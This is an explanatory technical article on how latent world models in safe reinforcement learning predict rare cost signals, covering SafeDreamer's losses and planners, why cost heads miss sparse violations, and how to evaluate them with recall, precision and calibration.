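# Learning rare cost signals in latent world models

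## What is a cost signal, and where does a latent world model predict it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost signal, which is usually 0 when a step satisfies the safety constraints and 1 when it breaks any of them. A step with a positive cost is called a violation.

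Many agents also learn a latent world model, a set of neural networks that compress the agent's observations into a vector, the latent state, and predict how each action changes that vector. The agent can then try out actions inside the model without acting in the real environment. These trials help with safety only if the model also predicts the cost, which is hard to learn because it is zero almost all the time.

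### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a cost function and a budget $b$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find

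$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less.

The constraint limits the expected total cost, not the cost of each step, so a policy that occasionally takes unsafe steps can still satisfy it. The usual benchmark budget is 25 per episode, which permits 25 unsafe steps on average if each has a cost of 1.

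A designer could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) argue that it is difficult to balance safety and task performance in a single reward, and that heavily engineered rewards can cause side effects that appear only once the agent is part of a larger system.

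*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated robots, tasks and constraints, is a common testing ground. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, Point has to reach a marked circle, which moves to a new random place each time Point arrives. According to the task's documentation page, the robot earns reward at every step in proportion to how much closer it gets to the circle, plus a bonus for arriving, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Level 1 has eight hazards, which are circular zones on the floor, and one vase that carries no cost.

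The robot incurs a cost when its distance from a hazard's centre is no greater than the hazard's size. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, this cost grows as the robot nears the centre, so it is not strictly 0 or 1. OpenAI's older Safety Gym, released in 2019, set every positive cost to 1 by default. Ji and colleagues object that this discards information, because sending a vase flying then counts the same as nudging it. Most work on world models still uses the 0-or-1 version.

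The robot can drive into hazards, and the straight line to the goal often runs through one. Ji and colleagues found that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, collected a reward of 26.3 per episode on level 1 at a cost of 48.2. TRPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method, reduced the cost to 22.9, within the budget of 25, but its reward fell to 19.0. If each violation costs 1, PPO was unsafe on about one step in twenty, and an agent that avoids hazards produces far fewer unsafe examples to learn from.

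### Inside the world model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds costs to DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent with a latent world model. Suppose Point is approaching a hazard and its only input is camera images. The parts of the model then work as follows.

- The encoder turns the current image into a compact code $z_t$, made of 48 variables with 48 possible classes each.
- The latent dynamics, a recurrent network, carries a memory $h_t$ from step to step. From the memory and the robot's action it predicts the next code, $\hat z_{t+1}$, before any new image arrives. Memory and code together make up the latent state $s_t$.
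- The decoder rebuilds the image from the latent state.
- The reward head maps the latent state to a predicted reward.
- The cost head maps the latent state to a predicted cost.

During normal operation, each new image corrects the code. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the predicted code $\hat z$ replaces $z$ at every step, and the heads score states the model generated itself. The decoder can stay off because neither planning nor policy training needs the decoded image.

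The simulator computes the true cost from the robot's and the hazard's coordinates. The cost head doesn't receive these coordinates, so it must predict the cost from the latent state. It can do so only if the encoder and the dynamics have kept the hazard's position in that state.

Huang and colleagues train all five parts together on batches of 64 recorded sequences, each 16 steps long. With their published weights written in, the loss to be minimised is

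$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \Big( 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[z_t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big] + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(z_t) \,\Vert\, \hat z_t\big] - \ln O(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln R(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln C(c_t \mid s_t) \Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they agree. Here it compares the code computed with the image, $z_t$, with the code predicted without it, $\hat z_t$. The operator sg ("stop-gradient") holds its argument fixed, so that training changes only the other code. The same comparison appears twice so that each code can be trained while the other is fixed.

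| Term | Weight | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation, $\mathrm{KL}[z_t \Vert \mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)]$ | 0.1 | Pulls the encoder's code towards something the dynamics can predict |
| Future prediction, $\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t) \Vert \hat z_t]$ | 0.5 | Pulls the dynamics' prediction towards the encoder's code |
| Observation, $-\ln O$ | 1.0 | Rewards a latent state from which the decoder can rebuild the image |
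| Reward, $-\ln R$ | 1.0 | Rewards a high probability for the reward that actually came |
| Cost, $-\ln C$ | 1.0 | Rewards a high probability for the cost that actually came |

The last three terms are negative log-likelihoods, so each is small when the model gave a high probability to what was recorded. They have equal weights but may not have equal influence, because a 64-by-64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers, while the cost is a single number that is nearly always 0. The cost term trains the cost head, and its gradient also flows back through the latent state into the encoder and the dynamics, which pushes them to keep information that helps predict costs.

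### What a cost head puts out

A log-likelihood leaves open what kind of distribution the head produces, and designs differ on this.

Safe SLAC, the agent of Hogewind and colleagues, models the cost with a Bernoulli distribution because the cost is binary in the environments tested. The model's other outputs are all Gaussian. The cost head takes in the action and the latent states before and after it, and outputs the probability $p$ that the step is a violation. The loss is $-\ln p$ if the step was a violation and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it was not. When the head predicts 2%, the loss is about 3.9 for a violation and about 0.02 for a safe step.

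*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, which predicts cost by discrete regression, turning the prediction of a number into a choice among bins. SafeDreamer's critics, described below, work the same way. They first transform the target with $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which squeezes large values together. The result falls between two neighbouring bins, which share the weight according to how close each is. With bins one unit apart, a cost of 1 becomes 0.69, so the bin at 1 gets 69% of the weight and the bin at 0 gets 31%. The network outputs a probability for every bin, and the loss is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the target weights.

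Discrete regression suits signals that vary widely in size. A 0-or-1 cost does not vary this way, so using discrete regression for it is close to using a more complicated classifier. SPOWL also differs from SafeDreamer by having no decoder and by training several cost heads. Without a decoder, it does not shape its latent state by reconstructing images or sensor readings. When it scores an imagined plan, it uses the highest cost that any head predicts at each step.

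A cost head can also predict more than whether a constraint is violated. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) plan inside a frozen latent world model whose learned heads predict a margin for each constraint. The margin is positive while the constraint holds and zero or negative once it is violated, so it also indicates how close a safe state is to violating the constraint. Training such a head requires margins in the data, which a plain cost signal does not provide.

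### Planning with the constrained cross-entropy method

Agents use imagined rollouts to choose an action at decision time and to train a policy in advance. SafeDreamer has versions for both uses.

For choosing on the spot, Huang and colleagues adopt the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. At every decision the planner goes through these steps:

1. It starts from the current latent state, with a Gaussian distribution over sequences of 15 actions.
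2. It samples 500 action sequences and rolls each one out in the world model.
3. It adds up the cost head's predictions along each rollout and scales the sum to the length of an episode.
4. It keeps the sequences whose scaled cost is under the budget and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all 500 by lowest cost instead.
5. It takes the best-ranked sequences, the elites, and refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them.

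After six rounds, the planner samples one sequence from the final distribution, and the robot carries out only its first action. The procedure then restarts from the new latent state. Each decision takes 45,000 imagined steps. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a compact version with the same fallback, but it returns the mean of the final distribution instead of a sample.

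The scaling in step 3 makes the test strict. In the camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the budget to 2.0 per 1,000-step episode, which is 0.002 per step, or 0.03 over a 15-step plan. A plan therefore fails if the cost head assigns a 5% chance of violation to even one step. They kept the budget above zero because a trained cost head predicts a tiny positive cost even for safe states. With a zero budget, hardly any plan would pass, and the planner would become too cautious to converge.

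Planning of this kind was in use before it was applied to latent states. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addressed sparse indicator signals for violations in Safety Gym, using an ensemble of neural networks to predict the dynamics and a separate model built from decision trees to predict cost. In SafeDreamer, the cost head uses the same latent state as the rest of the model, so an error in that state affects both the predicted motion and the predicted cost.

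### Training a policy in imagination

Planning at every step is slow, so another version of SafeDreamer trains a policy in advance. Training starts from latent states in recorded experience and runs the policy inside the world model for 15 steps from each one. The reward and cost heads predict the reward and cost at every step, and the policy is updated to raise the predicted reward and lower the predicted cost. At run time the policy chooses actions directly, without search.

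Fifteen steps cannot cover a whole episode, which is where the cost critic comes in. This is a separate network that estimates the total future cost from a latent state. The training target combines it with the cost head:

$$C^\lambda(s_t) = C(s_t) + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^\lambda(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $V_c$ is the critic's estimate, which also stands in for everything after the last imagined step. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 the target leans mostly on the cost head's step-by-step predictions and only a little on the critic until the rollout ends.

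The budget enters through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost. The policy maximises predicted reward minus the multiplier times the amount by which predicted cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero. SafeDreamer adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

Some agents with a cost head don't generate imagined experience. Hogewind and colleagues use the cost head to shape the latent state, then train the policy and the critics on latent states inferred from recorded sequences. This saves computation. Training on level 1 of the Goal task took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent that generates imagined experience.

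In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that the policy trained in imagination matched LAMBDA's reward on five camera tasks with 94.3% less cost. Latyshev and colleagues reran SafeDreamer in 2025 with sensor readings instead of images and got weaker results. On level 1 of the Goal task with the Point robot, its cost averaged 10.3 and varied widely between runs. With a car-like robot, its cost was 0 but its reward was only 6.6, while SPOWL reached a reward of 31.3 at a cost of 1.0. A cost near zero means little without the reward, because Safety-Gymnasium episodes begin in a safe place and a robot that stands still incurs no cost.

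### Where the predicted cost can go wrong

The cost signal can fail at six points between a hazard on the floor and the robot's next action. First, the observation may not include the hazard. Ji and colleagues found that one of the simulated range sensors in the original Safety Gym failed to detect low-lying objects. A forward-facing camera misses whatever is behind the robot, and SafeDreamer's experiments also used a rear view.

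The encoder may drop a hazard from the latent state even if it is in the image. If the latent state does include the hazard, the dynamics may move the imagined robot slightly wrong, so that it passes beside a hazard that the real robot would enter. Even when the predicted state is correct, the cost head may give it the wrong score. For example, SafeDreamer's head assigns small positive costs to safe states, which is a mild error compared with missing a violation.

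The cost critic adds its own errors because it learns partly from its earlier estimates. Hogewind and colleagues first set the Lagrange multiplier from the critic's predictions, but these were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. Standard corrections did not help, so they switched to the real cost of each training episode. This works for the multiplier, but the policy's updates still depend on the critic.

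Finally, the planner can fail even when every cost is exact. A hazard beyond the 15-step horizon does not affect a planner that only sums the cost head's predictions, so Huang and colleagues made a version with a cost critic. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues show a different failure in a two-dimensional navigation problem, where the lane to the goal runs through a forbidden region and the robot must either leave the lane or cross the region. They gave the planners exact dynamics and constraint values. The constrained cross-entropy method respected both constraints in all 20 runs but never reached the goal. Their own planner, with the constraint to give up first specified in advance, reached the goal in all 20.

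## Why does a cost head miss violations that are rare?

A cost head misses a violation when it gives a low score to an unsafe step. Rare violations are easy to miss because the training data contain few of them, a policy that becomes safer stops producing new ones, the exact step on which they happen is often uncertain, and some of them look almost the same as safe steps. More data helps when examples are scarce, but not when safe and unsafe steps look alike.

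### Too few violations in the training data

The base rate is the share of steps that are violations. A SafeDreamer batch holds 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 steps. At a base rate of 5%, close to that of the PPO agent in the Goal task, a batch contains about 51 violations on average. If each violation costs 1, SafeDreamer's budget of 2.0 per episode allows a base rate of at most 0.2%, which gives an average of about 2 violations per batch.

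Violations also come in clusters, because a robot that drives into a hazard usually stays inside for several steps. If each crossing lasts 10 steps and the base rate is 0.2%, a crossing begins every 5,000 steps on average, and a random 16-step sequence overlaps one about 0.5% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the batches would contain no violation. Most of the others would contain part of a single crossing, whose steps closely resemble each other because the robot approaches the same hazard from the same angle.

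Small samples tend to make a situation look safer than it is. Suppose 2% of the steps in some kind of situation are violations and the data include 30 such steps. The chance that none of the 30 is a violation is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, and a head that fits these data perfectly then gives the situation a score of 0. In the other 45% of cases, it gives a score of at least 3.3%, which is too high. These errors cancel out over many datasets, but a head trained on only one is more likely than not to score the situation as safe.

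Some evidence suggests that this shortage affects SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues varied the weight of unsafe steps in the cost loss and found that a higher weight might help reduce the agent's cost. They suggest that the weight makes up for the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, but this is a hypothesis, because they compared the agent's cost, not the head's accuracy.

### A safer policy produces fewer violations

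An agent with a world model usually collects its own training data and draws batches from a replay buffer of past experience. As the policy improves, the new data contain fewer violations. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the Atari game Pong. The events they had defined as catastrophes made up about 1 in 166 observations at first and about 1 in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. At the lower rate, a batch of 1,024 steps would contain 0.01 violations on average.

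The base rate falls faster if the buffer discards old steps. Suppose an agent violates the constraint on 5% of its first 100,000 steps and on 0.02% of the next 1.9 million. A buffer that keeps everything ends with a base rate of 0.27%, or nearly 3 violations per batch. A buffer that keeps only the latest million steps ends with 0.02%, or one violation for every five batches. However, most of the violations in the larger buffer come from an early policy, and the situations that the current policy gets into may look different.

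As a safe agent's policy improves, it commits fewer violations, so its cost head gets fewer examples to learn from. The reward head gets more, because the agent seeks out rewards. Most of the direct evidence on sparse signals comes from rewards, so it probably understates this part of the problem.

A network can also forget what it has already learned when new violations become scarce. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on data that no longer exercise them, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in deep Q-networks, which learn how much future reward each action will bring and have no world model. In one test problem, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far to the right. She can solve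 it by moving right below a single threshold and left above it. The Q-network soon found a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, it switched to always moving right, and the player fell again.

Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Once a policy avoids dangerous states, they become a tiny share of that data, whether the agent trains on recent experience or samples evenly from all of it. Nothing then stops the policy from drifting back towards them.

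Their remedy was a fear model, a separate classifier similar to a cost head that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They drew half of each training batch from a buffer of dangerous states and half from a buffer of safe ones, so dangerous states could not become rare in its training data. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Atari, the agents earned more reward in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but they had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids and a similar rate of them in Seaquest.

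This is only indirect evidence about cost heads. The network that forgot was a value network, and Lipton and colleagues protected the fear model from the start, so they did not show that an unprotected one would have forgotten too. They also found that sampling catastrophes more often did not help the plain Q-network, and concluded that the agent needs a danger zone that includes the steps leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

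An agent can also underestimate costs without forgetting anything. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) compared cost critics' estimates with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two standard constrained methods without a world model. The estimates were consistently too low during training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to noise, because a policy that looks for low cost favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. They too add a memory of unsafe states, but fill it with those that the previous version of the policy visited, so that the memory stays relevant to the current policy.

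Any such memory must contain dangerous states. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) criticises earlier danger-avoidance methods for having to sample these states, which could damage a real robot. It proposes a learned penalty that deters the agent from dangerous states even if it has never experienced them directly.

### The moment of the violation is uncertain

Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, studied a third cause in reward heads, which are commonly trained with squared error. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on one step and the head predicts it one step early. The squared error is 1 for the false prediction and 1 for the missed reward, a total of 2. Predicting 0 throughout gives an error of only 1. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed that reward heads leave out sparse rewards because doing so reduces their loss.

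The same arithmetic applies to a cost of 1, but the head has a better option than leaving it out. If the violation is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, the head can predict it at one step, predict almost no cost at any step, or spread its prediction evenly across the five. The table also gives results for cross-entropy, the loss that Safe SLAC uses for its cost head. These results use predictions of 0.002 and 0.998 in place of 0 and 1, because cross-entropy is infinite when a head gives probability 0 to something that happens.

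| Prediction over the five steps | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 on one step, 0.002 on the others | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.002 on every step | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 on every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Under both losses, the best prediction is 0.2 on every step. Compared with predicting almost zero, this lowers squared error by 20% and cross-entropy by 60%. A head trained on squared error therefore gains little by predicting 0.2, and with limited training its predictions may stay close to zero.

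Whether a spread prediction counts as a miss depends on how the agent uses it. The five scores still add up to 1, so SafeDreamer's planner, which compares the sum with its tight budget, would reject this plan. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones, might step in only when a score passes 0.5, so it would never step in here.

Some designs do not preserve the total. SafeDreamer's critics average on the symlog scale and then convert the result back. A cost of 1 has a symlog value of 0.69. Averaged over five steps, that becomes 0.14, which converts back to 0.15 instead of 0.2, so the five steps total 0.74 instead of 1. The shortfall is modest for a 0-or-1 cost, but it grows quickly with the size of the signal.

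Timing matters less for hazards than for collisions. A robot that crosses a hazard zone violates the constraint on many consecutive steps, and only the timing of the first and last is hard to predict. If the environment assigns a cost to a collision only on the step of first contact, the cost head misses the whole signal when it gets that step wrong.

### A violation that looks like a safe step

Sometimes the model's observations don't show whether a violation is happening. Lee and colleagues show images from just before and just after a large reward that look nearly the same. In one task, the reward comes when a block first touches a bin, but the camera does not show the moment of contact. The same problem arises with costs when a robot's bumper stops a millimetre short of a wall.

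If 100 recorded steps look the same to the model and 3 of them are violations, the cost head's best prediction for each step is a 3% chance of violation. A larger head or more data of the same kind will not improve this prediction. Only new information, such as touch sensor readings or a memory of earlier steps, can do that.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an estimation gap, where the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is violating a constraint now, and a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but hard to predict from the available observations. Look-alike steps are an estimation gap, while uncertain timing is often a prediction gap.

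### What the loss function guarantees

It is tempting to conclude that a head which sees 998 safe steps for every 2 violations must lean towards "safe". With the usual losses this is not so. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of a violation given the latent state, and $p$ the head's output. The expected squared error is

$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-\eta)$. The expected cross-entropy is

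$$-\eta \ln p - (1-\eta)\ln(1-p),$$

with derivative $(p-\eta)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Both derivatives are zero only at $p=\eta$, so both losses are smallest when the head outputs the true probability. Statisticians call losses with this property strictly proper. For a cost that can take any value, squared error is smallest at the conditional mean, the average cost given the state.

Expected absolute error is smallest at the median, and the median of a 0-or-1 cost is 0 whenever a violation is less likely than not. A head trained on absolute error therefore does best by predicting 0 for every such state, even if it carries some risk.

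Imbalance alone therefore changes the correct prediction without biasing an ideal head. If a camera view is 100 times as common on violations as on safe steps, the odds of a violation given that view are 100 times the base-rate odds.

| Base rate | Violations per batch of 1,024 steps | Correct score for the view | Cross-entropy per step if the head always outputs the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
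| 5% | 51 | 84% | 0.199 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% | 0.014 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |

A head with these scores is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. But with a threshold of 0.5, it flags the view when the base rate is 5% and not when it is 0.2%. The problem is the threshold, because 0.5 is right only if missing a violation is as bad as flagging a safe step. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.01, and the head would flag the view at both base rates.

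The last column shows one reason why limited training matters. At a base rate of 0.2%, a head that ignores the latent state and always outputs 0.2% has a loss of 0.014 per step. Learning to tell safe states from unsafe ones can reduce the loss by at most that much, about a fourteenth of the possible reduction at a 5% base rate. The head's predictions can therefore stay near the base rate for a long time before it learns to separate the two.

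The guarantee also applies only on average over the training data, so it does not constrain the head's output in states absent from that data. Lipton and colleagues faced this problem when they bounded the harm that an imperfect fear model can do. Their bound on the model's average error holds for the states that the previous policy visited. To extend it to the new policy, they added a term for how much the two policies' visits differ.

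States that look alike make this worse. When a safer policy lowers the base rate of violations from 5% to 0.2%, the correct score for the camera view above falls from 84% to 17%. The lower score is right for the cautious policy that produced the data, but it can be wrong for plans that policy would never have carried out, and planners consider many such plans.

### What the reward head in DreamerV3 missed

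Lee and colleagues looked for the effects of sparse signals in DreamerV3, the agent that SafeDreamer extends. They measured rewards, not costs, on four tasks:

- In RoboDesk, a robot arm completes three manipulation tasks in order and earns a bonus of 300 for each.
- In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to one orientation after another, with the same bonus.
- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck.
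- In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the player earns 1 for reaching each of 22 achievements for the first time.

On all four tasks, the reward head failed to predict many of the sparse rewards in the episodes examined. In Crafter, where the miss rate was measured, it missed most of them. A reward counted as predicted if the head's output on that exact step was more than half the true value.

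That measure cannot distinguish between the possible causes. A head that spread its prediction over five steps would fail it every time, even if it had recognised the event. Lee and colleagues describe Crafter as deterministic and fully observable, but its rewards can still be ambiguous. An achievement is rewarded only the first time the player reaches it, and a single image may not show whether that has already happened, so two steps that look the same can carry different rewards.

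On two of the tasks, Lee and colleagues linked the missing predictions to failures of the policy. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably detect when the second task was completed, and the policy got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, the head missed the reward for successful dumping, and the policy often dropped rocks outside the truck. The policy's failures could instead have caused the missing predictions, because a policy that rarely finishes the second task gives the head few examples of it. But when they trained the same agent on rewards smoothed over neighbouring steps, it improved on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, which is good evidence that the missing predictions contributed to the failures.

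In Crafter, smoothing improved the reward predictions for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but the agents played worse with the versions that spread each reward both forwards and backwards in time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward head had begun to predict rewards that never came. Finding more of the rare events is therefore not enough if false alarms also increase.

They then tested three possible explanations for the misses, all on RoboDesk.

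DreamSmooth tested whether data imbalance was the cause by oversampling sequences that contained a sparse reward. Each training sequence was drawn from that group with probability 0.5, and otherwise at random from the whole buffer. In a batch of SafeDreamer's shape, the same rule would select about 32 sequences because they contain a violation. The agent did better than plain DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with reward smoothing, so imbalance was part of the problem but not all of it. Oversampling only repeats examples already in the buffer, so it adds no new kinds of event and doesn't make the timing of a reward easier to predict.

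The standard cost head had 4 layers of 768 units. Heads with 5 layers of 1,024 units and 6 layers of 1,280 units made a negligible difference, so a lack of capacity did not cause the misses.

DreamerV3 uses a discrete regression loss. Switching to squared error did not solve the problem, and absolute error made the agent much worse, as expected, because predicting the median minimises absolute error.

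Lee and colleagues used the symlog transform with every loss they compared, so their comparison could not reveal a problem with the transform. On the symlog scale, RoboDesk's bonus of 300 becomes 5.7. If the bonus is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, the average on that scale is 1.1 per step, which converts back to about 2, while the correct average is 60. A plot of such predictions would look as if the head had left the bonus out. This may explain some of the omissions on RoboDesk and Hand, but the effect would be much smaller for a cost of 0 or 1.

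### Evidence since 2023

Later work supports the view that sparse signals are hard for DreamerV3, but it raises doubts about whether the head is always the cause. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, trained DreamerV3 agents to follow a lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward was 1 if the car reached its goal without a collision and 0 on every other step, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. An agent trained on this reward alone succeeded on 0% of its training routes. A second agent with the same reward succeeded on 92% when its latent dynamics were also trained to match those of a teacher, an agent that had learned from a detailed reward at every step.

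Both agents had the same kind of reward head, so the improvement came through the latent state. That suggests a sparse signal can be too weak to shape a useful latent state, however capable the head is. But Khanzada and Kwon did not measure the head's accuracy, and an agent that almost never succeeds gives its head almost no positive examples to learn from.

They also tried hindsight experience replay, which relabels recorded episodes as if a place the car reached had been its goal. This creates positive examples without new driving. It raised success on the training routes to 66%, which fits the idea that there had been too few positive examples. On a harder task, overtaking another car, relabelling reached only 1% success, while the agent that learned from the teacher's dynamics reached 93%.

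The most recent evidence on costs is more encouraging. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) added cost heads to a latent world model for teams of agents. In one set of tasks, the teams fought battles in the video game StarCraft, and the cost was a sparse signal, the loss of units. When predicted cost had the same weight as predicted reward in policy training on one of these tasks, the team incurred less than half the cost of a team that ignored cost, and it also won more battles.

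A head that missed most of the losses could hardly have produced this result. Shmueli and Shperberg interpret it as evidence that the model's cost estimates were not limiting safety. In a second task, which limited a simulated robot's speed, they traced a failure to meet the cost limit to a Lagrange multiplier that rose too slowly.

No method in their StarCraft tests met a limit of zero losses within the allowed number of interactions, so the teams kept losing units and the data kept including examples of losses. When a policy becomes so safe that it almost never fails, the cost head has far fewer examples to learn from.

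## How can a cost head be tested when violations are rare?

If 0.2% of steps are violations, a cost head that scores every step as safe is right 99.8% of the time but misses every violation. A useful test has to score the head separately on violations and safe steps. It also needs enough violations, on states like the ones the planner will reach.

### What to measure instead of accuracy

Suppose a test set holds 100,000 steps, of which 200 are violations. One head scores every step as safe. Another flags 180 of the violations but also flags 998 of the safe steps (1%).

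| Measure | Definition | Head that always predicts "safe" | Head that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all steps scored correctly | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Recall | Share of violations flagged | 0% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe steps flagged | 0% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of violations and of safe steps scored correctly | 50% | 94.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged steps that are violations | undefined | 15% |

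When violations are rare, a head that never predicts one can have higher accuracy than a useful head. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the score of any head that always gives the same answer. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* reports a similar gap on real data, where a classifier that judged from colour images whether wax was overheating had 87% accuracy but only 63% balanced accuracy.

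Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, which is rarely right for safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) compared safety filters for a simulated car whose truly unsafe states they could compute (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*). Two of the filters had balanced accuracies of 93% and 92%, but one missed 3% of the unsafe states and the other missed 13%.

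Precision shows what the false alarms amount to. With recall $R$, false-alarm rate $F$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,b}{R\,b + F(1-b)}.$$

The head that catches 90% has a precision of 83% at a base rate of 5%, 15% at 0.2% and 0.09% at 0.001%, while its balanced accuracy stays at 94.5%. For half of its alarms to be real at the 0.2% base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.18%. Many test sets contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. On such a set, this head's precision would be 99%, which doesn't measure how often its alarms would be real in use.

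All these figures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.002 when the base rate is 0.2%. The more common ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It can look nearly perfect for a rare event, because a false-alarm rate of 1% covers only a hundredth of its axis even when it means five or six false alarms for every correct alarm.

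Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A head that outputs the base rate on every step is calibrated but can't distinguish between plans, so calibration is useful only alongside recall and precision.

### A cost budget and a safety filter need different measures

A planner like SafeDreamer's adds up the predicted costs and compares the total with a budget, so the size of every score matters. If all of a head's scores are half what they should be, the planner accepts plans with up to twice the permitted cost. Measuring calibration can reveal this error, but the precision–recall curve cannot, because it depends only on how the head ranks the steps.

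For this use, calibration matters most for low scores because there are so many of them. A spurious 0.002 on every safe step adds up to 2.0 over a 1,000-step episode, which is SafeDreamer's entire budget for camera tasks. If the head that catches 90% of violations output 1 on each flagged step and 0 elsewhere, it would predict an average total of about 11.8 for an episode with 2 violations, nearly six times the true cost.

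A safety filter only compares the cost head's score with a threshold, so halving both leaves every decision the same. The important measures are the head's recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Recall determines how many unsafe actions get through, and the false-alarm rate determines how often the filter interrupts a robot that is acting safely.

### Where the test states come from

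The same head can score well or badly depending on which latent states it has to judge. There are three common settings:

- Encoded real observations: the tester encodes recorded images and compares the head's scores with the recorded costs. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), for example, a failure classifier reads encoded images and a simulator supplies the labels.
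- Open-loop imagined rollouts: the model receives a few real observations and then predicts the next latent states from the recorded actions alone. The tester compares the head's score for each predicted state with the cost recorded at that step.
- States the planner chooses: the planner picks the actions, the robot carries them out, and the tester compares the predicted cost with the cost that followed.

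If a head does well on encoded observations and badly on imagined rollouts of the same episodes, either the dynamics have drifted or the head cannot predict cost from the states they produce. Both tests use recorded actions, but a planner may try actions that the recording policy never took. Because it searches for low predicted cost, it also favours sequences where the model's errors make that cost too low, as *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out.

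In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for an offline test that would predict how well a planner performs. They trained a latent world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of a simulated moon landing and saved 100 versions of it during training. In one run, the planner's average return rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling. They computed 108 summaries from the saved models and the recorded data, and none predicted the collapse better than chance. The most promising one failed on new training runs. They withdrew an earlier version's claim that such a test worked. This is indirect evidence about cost heads because the planner maximised predicted reward in one small environment, but the same gap between recorded data and planning applies to cost heads.

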